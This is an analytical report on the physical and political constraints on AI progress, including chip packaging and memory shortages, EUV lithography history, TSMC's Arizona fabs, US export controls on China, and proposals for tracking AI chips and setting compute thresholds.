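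Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded by building one of the world's largest packaging bases in Taibao, Taiwan, as Qin and Yang (2026) describe in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*. In April 2026 the research firm TrendForce still found packaging scarce, along with the equipment and materials for it, and 3 nm wafers had become scarce too. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* adds that Nvidia had reserved large volumes of all of these early.

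Memory has since become the bigger worry. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung also expects it to last for years. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) attributes this to growing demand and to manufacturing steps so complex that extra spending adds capacity slowly.

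Both companies gain if customers believe them, because a buyer who fears a long shortage will pay more and sign a longer contract. SK Hynix had just reported record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the opposite risk, overcapacity. A memory maker that expands now could open its new fabs just as demand falls, so it has reason to expand cautiously even when it has plenty of money.

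### Four decades of work on EUV

Researchers in the United States began testing this kind of light in 1981 for use in microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, applied the idea to chips, but when he presented an image in 1986, most of the audience did not believe him. The same year, reviewers for the US government dismissed a proposal from Bell Laboratories, saying nobody would ever need circuits so fine.

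| Date | Who paid | Sum | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 2005 | DARPA, the US defence research agency | About $1 billion | Advanced lithography of several kinds |
| 1992 | Intel | $200 million | Its own EUV research |
| 1997 | Intel and partners | $250 million | Research at US national laboratories |
| 2012 | Intel, Samsung and TSMC | Up to €1.38 billion | ASML's research over five years |
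| 2012 | Intel, Samsung and TSMC | Up to €4.19 billion | Shares in ASML |
| 2012 | ASML | $2.5 billion | Offer for Cymer, a maker of light sources |

The 1997 money came through EUV LLC, a consortium Intel set up after the US Department of Energy stopped funding the work. The US government would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese lithography companies, so Intel pushed for ASML instead. To join in 1999, ASML promised to build a US factory and buy 55 per cent of the components for its EUV machines from US suppliers. VerWey quotes the consortium's former head, who thought excluding Japan had prevented real competition. Canon dropped out by 2009 and Nikon in 2011, leaving ASML with a monopoly that resulted partly from a political decision.

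The consortium had hoped to have a machine on a factory floor in 2004. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". ASML shipped prototypes in 2006 and a production machine in 2013, but customers did not sell products made with EUV until 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme in 1997, had forecast that volume production would begin in 2006 and later admitted he was 13 years off, as Hofman (2022) recounts in *Making EUV*.

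Much of the delay in EUV came from the light source, which had to reach 250 watts before a machine could process 125 wafers an hour. Large sums did not end the delay quickly. Intel committed €829 million to ASML's research in July 2012, hoping to bring EUV and a larger wafer size forward by as much as two years, but the first products were still seven years away. The headline total for that year's deal overstates the research budget, because in Semiconductor Digest's figures only about a quarter of the maximum was for research and the rest bought shares.

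Chipmakers could wait for EUV because they had learned to print finer circuits with DUV by exposing the same layer several times. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. Each extra step takes time and can introduce defects. If every step ruined 1 per cent of the chips (an invented figure), 91 per cent would survive nine steps and 71 per cent would survive 34.

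### Copying a factory in Arizona

TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, is a better test of what money can do on its own, because TSMC already knew how to make the chips, could buy every machine and had the host government's support. In May 2020 TSMC announced plans for a $12 billion fab that would start production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. In July 2023 the company warned that it could not find enough skilled people to install the equipment. Its chairman considered flying in engineers from Taiwan, as Gordon (2023) reports in *TSMC complains it can’t find enough skilled workers*.

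TSMC's Arizona fab reached volume production in late 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. The City of Phoenix reports that the fab's yield, the share of chips that work, is comparable to yields in Taiwan. A host city has an interest in praising the project, but the fab also contributes to TSMC's profits (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*), which would be difficult with poor yields.

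TSMC's second Arizona fab has not gone faster. By December 2022 the company had started building it and planned to make 3 nm chips there in 2026. The date later slipped to 2028. In January 2026 TSMC moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Those customers include some of the world's richest companies, but they gained about a year at most. The building was complete in 2025, and the remaining two years or so go on installing machines, tuning the line until it produces good chips consistently, and letting each customer test its designs.

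Money has had a much larger effect on the size of the project. TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona, 22 times the original sum. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the number of facilities at 12, for an average of about $22 billion each. That is roughly half the cost of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, so AI companies could pay for fabs if money were the only constraint. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told President Trump that finishing an earlier $100 billion expansion in five years would be "very, very difficult" because skilled labour was short. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date, and it only began early work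 on its first Arizona packaging plant this year.

### China's attempt to build the whole chain

China has the money and the engineers but can't buy EUV machines. Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block their sale to China in 2018, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, and ASML has never sold one there. SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, has made 7 nm chips for Huawei since 2023 with DUV machines, a slower method that takes many extra steps.

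SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity, according to a Maybank analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), with buyers such as the AI company DeepSeek waiting over a year for the latest chips. That percentage measures how busy the factory is, and a full factory with poor yields can still produce few working chips. In that case, better yields would add supply without a new building.

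Huawei's market share gives a rough upper limit on its output. Nvidia accounted for 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, so Huawei and all other suppliers together had at most 45 per cent. To do without foreign suppliers, Chinese companies also need a domestic source of HBM, because the three main producers are all Korean or American.

China is showing signs of progress on machines. In July 2026 it began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Output is small, at five a year against ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), which finds Chinese suppliers much stronger in etching and deposition.

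The most striking evidence for optimists is a secret EUV prototype in Shenzhen, which Reuters revealed in December 2025. According to Modern Diplomacy's retelling, *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, former ASML engineers helped build the machine by early 2025, using parts from older ASML equipment and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography.

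Sceptics point to the gap between a prototype and a production machine. In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it says has 90 per cent Chinese components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that it reached 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. If output rises in proportion to power, a 15-watt machine would process about 7.5 wafers an hour, compared with 125 for ASML's 250-watt machine. Running nonstop for a year, the 15-watt machine could finish about 7,300 wafers if each needed nine EUV steps. TSMC planned to make over 600,000 wafers a year at its first two Arizona fabs.

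*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Ahn adds that China announced a DUV machine years ago, but says he has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production. Production of DUV machines began in July, which weakens that comparison a little but doesn't show that a fab can run on them.

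The two sides are partly forecasting different events. ASML's prototype printed its first test chips in 2008, two years after delivery, and products reached customers 11 years later. A working Chinese chip in 2028 or 2030 would match the 2008 milestone. Volume production would then begin around 2040 at ASML's pace, or in the mid-2030s at twice that pace. China could well go faster than ASML, since its engineers know that the method works and some have built such machines before. But ASML could buy mirrors from Zeiss, which the Chinese team has struggled to match. The mid-2030s seem a reasonable central guess for large volumes. A government that ignores costs could get small quantities earlier, perhaps enough for a few military or research uses.

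### What money can and cannot hasten

Money works best when a company adds factories of a kind it already runs, as with TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan and its long list of Arizona fabs, though each factory still takes years. Money helps less with tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. China has tried to buy this knowledge. Its recruiters offered foreign chip experts signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000, and the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers, according to the sources TrendForce cites. About 100 recent graduates now take components apart and reassemble them while cameras film their desks. Hiring can shorten the search for a solution, but a few former ASML engineers don't have all the knowledge held by the company's thousands of suppliers.

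Suppliers limit ASML too. When the company tried to raise EUV output from 40 machines a year to about 60 in 2022, it could hire staff and build cleanrooms, but its main difficulty was getting suppliers to expand. Many of them have only one customer for the part they make and would have idle equipment if orders fell. Yield also improves slowly, because engineers have to run wafers, find the defects, adjust the process and run more wafers, and each round takes time however much the fab's owner spends.

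### The influence of a few firms and governments

Loosening this constraint requires cooperation from companies in at least six places: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, though action in just one of them can tighten it. The Dutch government can refuse an export licence for an EUV machine, and a German ban on selling mirrors would stop ASML from building any. The US government has influence over these machines because Cymer's light sources come from San Diego and because of the terms ASML accepted in 1999. TSMC and the memory makers have a less visible kind of power, since they decide which AI developers get chips first in a shortage.

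People who want to make AI safer could influence more developers through chip production than through electricity. A developer can leave a state that sets conditions on grid connections, but a condition on the output of TSMC or SK Hynix would affect nearly every frontier developer outside China, and those developers would have no comparable supplier for years. However, the chipmakers would resist losing sales, and the governments involved would have to agree on the condition's purpose.

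Using this influence also gives other countries a reason to escape it. China's recruitment drive began in 2019, the year after the US started pressing the Dutch. China wanted its own chip industry anyway, so the restrictions probably explain only part of the effort. Allowing an export is harder to reverse than blocking one, because a government can approve a licence next year that it refused this year, but it cannot easily recover a machine that ASML has already delivered. The engineers in Shenzhen took parts for their prototype from such machines.

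## US rules on selling AI chips to China

Governments can change export controls, the rules on which goods companies may sell to which foreign buyers, faster than most other constraints on AI. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit China's access to the most powerful AI chips. The Biden and Trump administrations have both changed the limits repeatedly, usually within weeks and once through a social media post.

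### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and decides on licences. A 2018 law gave the executive branch broad powers over exports, so none of the changes below needed a vote in Congress.

| Date | Change | Who decided | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to sell China the most advanced AI chips | Commerce Department under Biden | In force within two weeks |
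| October 2023 | Stricter limits that covered chips designed for the Chinese market | Commerce Department under Biden | In force for Nvidia within a week |
| December 2024 | Licences required for high-bandwidth memory sold separately | Commerce Department under Biden | About four weeks |
| January 2025 | Licensing system for AI chips worldwide | Commerce Department under Biden | Due in four months, never enforced |
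| April 2025 | Licences required for Nvidia's H20 | Commerce Department under Trump | At once, by letter to Nvidia |
| May 2025 | Worldwide system abandoned | Commerce Department under Trump | At once, with formal repeal 18 months later |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Trump administration | Three months after the ban |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | President Trump | Announced in a post, with a rule five weeks later |
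| November 2026 | Licences required for foreign data centres serving Chinese firms | Treasury and National Security Council, through BIS | In force three days after filing |

The worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious of these. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that it capped the computing power that a middle tier of countries could import and required big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their capacity at home. It was meant to make other countries depend on American equipment before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that this left exporters unsure which parts still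 applied until BIS repealed most of the rule in November 2026.

Policy on individual chips has been just as unstable. The H20 ban of April 2025 forced Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. By August the company was getting licences again, in return for giving the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, eight months after the ban, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 too, with 25 per cent going to the government. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, which opposed the sales.

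Members of Congress have also tried to tighten the rules, with less success. Senator Elizabeth Warren says Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove chip restrictions from the 2025 defence bill. The House passed a separate bill on renting chips remotely, but it was not yet law on 12 November, when International Business Times published *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). BIS issued a rule first, about 14 weeks after *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the agency was mapping how Chinese firms rent chips abroad. Congress probably still had some influence without passing a law, since Morrison Foerster mentions expectations of intense congressional oversight as part of the background.

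### Performance limits, licences and headquarters

The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast in two ways. They had to calculate quickly and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters when thousands of chips train one model together. In 2023 BIS dropped the second test and relied on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

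An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, which was well above the limit of 4,800. BIS also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, so that companies could not get around the rule by selling many small, powerful chips in place of a large one.

Exporters can apply to BIS for a licence to sell chips above the limits. For sales to China, BIS long started from a presumption of refusal, but in January 2026 it began to consider H200 applications case by case. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten the controls by changing how it handles applications, without changing the published limits.

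BIS also applies a headquarters test to buyers. It treats a company's Singapore subsidiary, for example, as Chinese if the company or its ultimate parent has its head office in China. This makes it harder for Chinese companies to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries, but until November 2026 the test applied mainly to whoever received the chips, so a Malaysian company could lawfully buy them and rent them to a Chinese one.

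### How Chinese buyers adapted

Nvidia first responded by designing chips that fell just under the limits. It made the A800 by slowing the A100's connection to other chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, without changing its calculating speed. Chinese firms could buy the A800 for about a year before the 2023 rule covered it. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly than an H100 but has fast memory. This made it poor for training but quite good for running finished models.

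Renting chips abroad became more important after the H20 ban. TechSpot, citing *Financial Times* interviews, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moved training of their latest models to data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. They technically complied with the rules by using foreign-owned sites. This was somewhat less convenient, but it gave them better chips than Nvidia could legally sell them in China.

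Some chips reach China through smuggling. Nvidia sells most of its chips to computer makers, which build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies, so a server can pass through several owners before someone diverts it to China. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to total computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of that comes from Chinese-made chips and remote access, but smuggled chips and legal imports both play a "non-negligible role".

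### The rule on foreign data centres

The rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 targets rented computing. Although BIS normally makes these decisions, it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (BIS, 2026).

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Those chips would draw only 1.3 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 watts per H100. They could run a business's software but are of little use for frontier training, because at 40 per cent of their maximum speed they would need about two years to train a model the size of GPT-4.

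Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the licence requirement, because BIS counts data centres together if they share resources over a network. The requirement also applies when an existing data centre changes its customers after buying the chips. Sites that already served Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

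BIS also began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. This rule is simpler to enforce than the threshold because a customs officer can see where a shipment is going but not who will use the chips remotely. However, it burdens many firms that have nothing to do with China.

The rule is an "interim final rule", so it already applies, but it could still change because BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also says some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals are contestable.

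### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The senators wanted to know about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and that press reports have linked to diversion to China. When the chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether anyone was smuggling chips, Huang said that he "regretfully" believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (transcript in Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). He blamed leaks along a complicated supply chain and asked the government to help stop them.

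Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, made the narrower claim that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. Warren accused him of having lied earlier when he said there was no evidence of smuggling. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

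Huang has good reason to play down smuggling, so his admission is fairly strong evidence that it happens. It is weak evidence of the scale, which he may not know. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he told Senator Andy Kim that the final users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was "a real problem". The November rule depends heavily on what exporters know about those users. Nvidia has developed software to help locate its chips, though Huang said some customers and countries might refuse it.

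He also defended selling older chips to China where the government permits it, which Senator Katie Britt called "totally unacceptable". Senators from both parties agreed with her, and Scott wanted several export control bills included in the annual defence bill. Passing a statute would take longer than issuing a BIS rule, but a later president could not cancel the statute with a social media post.

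### How far China is behind

American frontier developers lead their Chinese rivals by six to nine months, and the US has about seven times China's computing capacity, according to Dan Wang in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026). If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a sevenfold gap equals about 15 months of growth. The lead in models is only about half that. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference with better methods and some by distilling American models. They can also devote a larger share of their chips to training.

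Export controls explain only part of the shortage, because American companies also have more revenue to spend on chips. But the controls do seem to matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese AI chip, performed 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, which was released in 2022.

China has plenty of electricity, so its data centres are a useful test of whether chips are the binding constraint. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. The campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment but only about 7 per cent of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2, and the researchers expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.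 They attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to the export controls.

The new rule puts much of China's remaining access at risk. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate by Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of Chinese firms' AI computing. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that this overseas capacity would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100) at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Renting even 1 million H100-equivalents from unlinked data centres under the threshold would take more than 1,300 sites.

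Those estimates allow a rough calculation of what the rule could achieve. If 1 million is 30 per cent of the total, Chinese firms have about 2.3 million H100-equivalents from other sources. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this number doubles in 2027.

| End of 2027 | From other sources | Overseas | Total (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 4.7 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| With all overseas access cut off | 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 |

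Chinese firms would have 37 per cent less computing power than otherwise. If their other sources kept doubling every year, they would reach 7.5 million about eight months late. Eight months is close to the upper limit at this growth rate, because some sites will get licences or evade the rule, and developers can use their chips more efficiently. Their models would probably be delayed by less than that.

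Companies began to report consequences within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the next generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Executives rarely exaggerate bad news to investors, although both companies gain from having someone else to blame for delays. Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-east Asia.

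The start-ups may suffer most. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had invested early in data centres in China, while Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent from these larger rivals. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3, the model that Stanciuc says exposed the gap in the rules.

### Restrictions from Beijing

China's government can also restrict Chinese firms' access to US chips. It has urged firms to use Chinese chips, and it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so the shipment was worth at least 600,000 H100-equivalents. This is three-fifths of the overseas computing power that the US government set out to restrict.

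US permission alone is not enough to get AI chips into China. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s there even though it holds some US licences. For a chip to reach a Chinese data centre legally, the US government, the Chinese government and Nvidia must all agree.

Beijing could also retaliate. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that on 17 November China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone on remote access. If the countermeasures affected supplies that American companies need, the rule would cost well over Nvidia's lost sales.

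### Buying time or speeding up self-reliance

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power matters most in the next few years, so a delay is valuable even if China eventually makes its own chips. The Institute for Progress warned that H200 sales would give Chinese firms better chips than any they could make at home.

Opponents of a ban reply that it creates a protected market for Huawei. Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. On this view, Chinese developers who keep buying from Nvidia will keep writing software for its chips, and Huawei will have fewer customers to learn from. Kok and colleagues report that the November rule is likely to turn domestic chips from a backup into a priority.

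The ban can both cut off rented computing and help Huawei, but the loss of computing is immediate, while Huawei's advantages accumulate slowly. SMIC's factories are already nearly full, so extra orders can't produce many more chips until the company gets more machines, which separate export controls limit. The ban does let Huawei charge higher prices and leads more engineers to adapt their software to its chips.

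Beijing's refusal of the H200s further weakens the opponents' argument. If the Chinese government turns away better chips to protect its own industry, selling more of them is unlikely to persuade it to give up on self-reliance. Selling chips might have worked better in 2022, before Chinese firms had seen Washington change the rules so many times.

As with a pause on data centres, the extra time helps safety only if someone uses it for safety work. An American lead of a year might let developers spend a few months testing a dangerous model without falling behind. But the politicians who support controls mostly want the United States to win the AI race. In his opening statement, published in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott described a race that the United States must neither lose nor sit out. Chip controls could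 make it easier for American developers to slow down, but they don't require anyone to do so.

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

An earlier dispute shows how a country responds when a neighbour restricts supplies for its chip industry. On 1 July 2019 Japan's trade ministry announced that from 4 July exporters would need individual licences to sell three materials to South Korea. Companies had previously shipped under general licences lasting up to three years, but now each application could take about 90 days. Japan cited security concerns, but South Koreans widely saw the measure as retaliation for court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War.

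Two of the materials were essential for making chips. Fabs use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers, and they use photoresist as the light-sensitive coating in lithography. The third, fluorinated polyimide, is used in flexible screens.

Samsung and SK Hynix drew on stocks and searched for other suppliers, Japan began approving some shipments in August, and the factories kept running. The South Korean government promised about 7.8 trillion won ($6.5 billion) over seven years for research into materials, parts and equipment. A Korean company, Soulbrain, expanded its output of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials started mass-producing hydrogen fluoride gas in 2020. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization, and dropped the case when Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

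Korean trade figures show how unevenly the dependence fell.

| Material | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2018 | Share in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | About 42% | About 8% |
| Photoresist | About 93% | About 77% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | About 45% | About 33% |

Hydrogen fluoride was the easiest to replace, because Korean companies already knew how to make it and mainly had to purify it further. Photoresist is more complicated, and a chipmaker must test it at length before changing suppliers. Even the 77 per cent figure understates the remaining dependence on Japanese companies, since some of the new supply came from a Belgian plant partly owned by Japan's JSR.

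The Korean case fits the argument that restrictions speed up self-reliance, but mainly for goods the buyer could already almost make. AI chips are much harder to replace than photoresist, and China faces tighter restrictions and has fewer alternative suppliers. South Korea could buy from Belgium and the United States, while no country will sell China an EUV machine. Judging by South Korea's experience, Chinese companies will probably replace the simpler chemicals and tools first and stay short of advanced chips for much longer.

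The threat of a cutoff was enough to make South Korea launch its programme, although Japan never stopped supply completely. Much of China's drive for self-reliance would likewise probably continue if Washington relaxed its rules, because Chinese firms would have to plan for the next reversal. A president can withdraw a chip rule in a day, but Chinese developers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips have less reason to return to Nvidia.

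## Tracking AI chips before they spread

Export controls determine who may buy an AI chip, but they don't show where the chip is a year later. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should start recording and monitoring chips now, so that they could restrain AI development later if they judged it too dangerous. The paper's recommendations aim to preserve the option of a halt without imposing one, an approach similar to what Collingridge advised for young technologies.

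### The restraint that Barnett has in mind

The argument assumes the kind of restraint that Barnett and three colleagues proposed in 2025 as an international agreement. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. To enforce the ban, they would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and check that nobody used them for banned training. They would track new chips from the factory to make sure only those sites received them. They would also restrict research that weakens the limit, such as work on more efficient training, and let other states verify all of this. People could still use existing models.

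Barnett thinks that milder policies, such as slowing development or requiring certain safety techniques, need much the same monitoring, because a government can't be sure of compliance unless it knows what the chips are doing. A government that relies on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports needs less monitoring.

The plan concentrates on training because training is much easier to oversee than the use of a finished model. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 watts per H100, the training cluster draws 17 to 170 megawatts, while eight chips draw less than 14 kilowatts. Inspectors can find the cluster from its power supply, but the eight chips would fit in an ordinary office.

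A finished model is also easy to copy. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett points out that a developer who deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government. The plan therefore has to stop people from training a dangerous model. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help someone build a model that could, or do either after modification.

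### Which losses are permanent

Barnett describes 15 developments that could make restraint impossible or much harder, and rates how difficult each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Loss of trust in chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Training limits | | Training spread over many small clusters; failed research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and heavier computing during use |
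| Dangerous models | | | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people |
| Politics | AI companies' influence; states refusing verification; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, but they fit the earlier observation that knowledge is easier to spread than to contain. All five of the nearly permanent losses involve a method or model that somebody already has, while most of the reversible losses are political.

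A reversible loss can still lead to a permanent one. Barnett marks eight of the other 14 developments, including states' refusal of verification, as possible direct causes of someone building a dangerous model. A government might refuse inspectors for two years and then change its mind, but it could not undo a model that developers there had trained in the meantime.

### The recommendations and their price

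Barnett wants governments to find existing stocks of AI chips, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing from cloud companies instead of owning chips. Governments would also fund research into monitoring and restrict exports of manufacturing equipment to keep the number of chip producers small. AI companies would have to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and chip stocks, and protect whistleblowers. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their largest data centres are.

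The paper describes the present costs as "relatively small" without giving a figure. This seems right for the record-keeping but doubtful for some of the other measures. Equipment makers lose sales when a government blocks exports, and steering small buyers to the cloud would give more business to a few very large companies.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so Barnett advises acting before there is a clear signal. That reasoning could justify almost any precaution, but it is most convincing for measures that are cheap and useful anyway, such as a chip register that also helps enforce export controls.

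Starting late would do less damage with chips than with models, because newer chips soon provide more computing power in total than the old ones. If a register covered every new chip and the computing power sold each quarter kept growing at Epoch AI's rate of 2.5-fold a year, then after one year the chips sold before the register began would make up 40 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. Their share would fall to 16 per cent after two years and 6 per cent after three. But the old chips would still exist, and better methods would let their owners do more with them.

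### How long a compute limit lasts

Some laws already use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess that risk and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it 15 months later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check the figures developers reported.

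Algorithmic progress is the larger difficulty. Suppose developers need 10²⁶ FLOP today to produce a dangerous capability. If better methods cut the requirement threefold each year, after three years they will need 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the requirement falls 60-fold each year, they will need about 4.6 × 10²⁰. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that span this range.

The table converts these numbers into H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. Its last column assumes a hypothetical rule that leaves clusters of up to 100 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of 100 could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, one-eightieth of today's requirement.

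| Yearly progress | FLOP needed after 3 years | Chips needed after 3 years | Time until 100 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 for 100 days | Never |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 for 100 days | 4 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 for two weeks | 13 months |

The number of years the rule lasts is the logarithm of the gap (here 80) divided by the logarithm of yearly progress. Tightening the exemption to ten chips adds about two years at the slower rate but less than seven months at the faster one. If progress is sixfold a year, the top of the range that Bengio and colleagues give, the original rule lasts about two and a half years.

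The estimates probably differ so much because they measure different things. The low one comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of how much computing language models needed to predict text to a given accuracy. They found that better methods doubled the effect of a given amount of computing about every eight months, which is 2.8 times a year. The 60-fold figure comes from a December 2025 post by Scher, one of Barnett's co-authors on the proposed agreement. It describes "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the computing needed to match an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up know the goal is achievable, and they can use better training data or learn from a stronger model's outputs. The resulting reductions in computing may hardly show up in a measure of text prediction.

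The relevant rate depends on the rule's purpose. A government trying to keep a known capability out of general circulation should worry about catch-up progress. A government trying to hold the frontier in place can expect a rate closer to the lower one, because the leading developers have no stronger model to copy. Sixty-fold progress would also be hard to sustain for three years, since one chip would then be able to do in two weeks what had taken 29,000 chips more than three months. Even so, Barnett thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research as well as compute.

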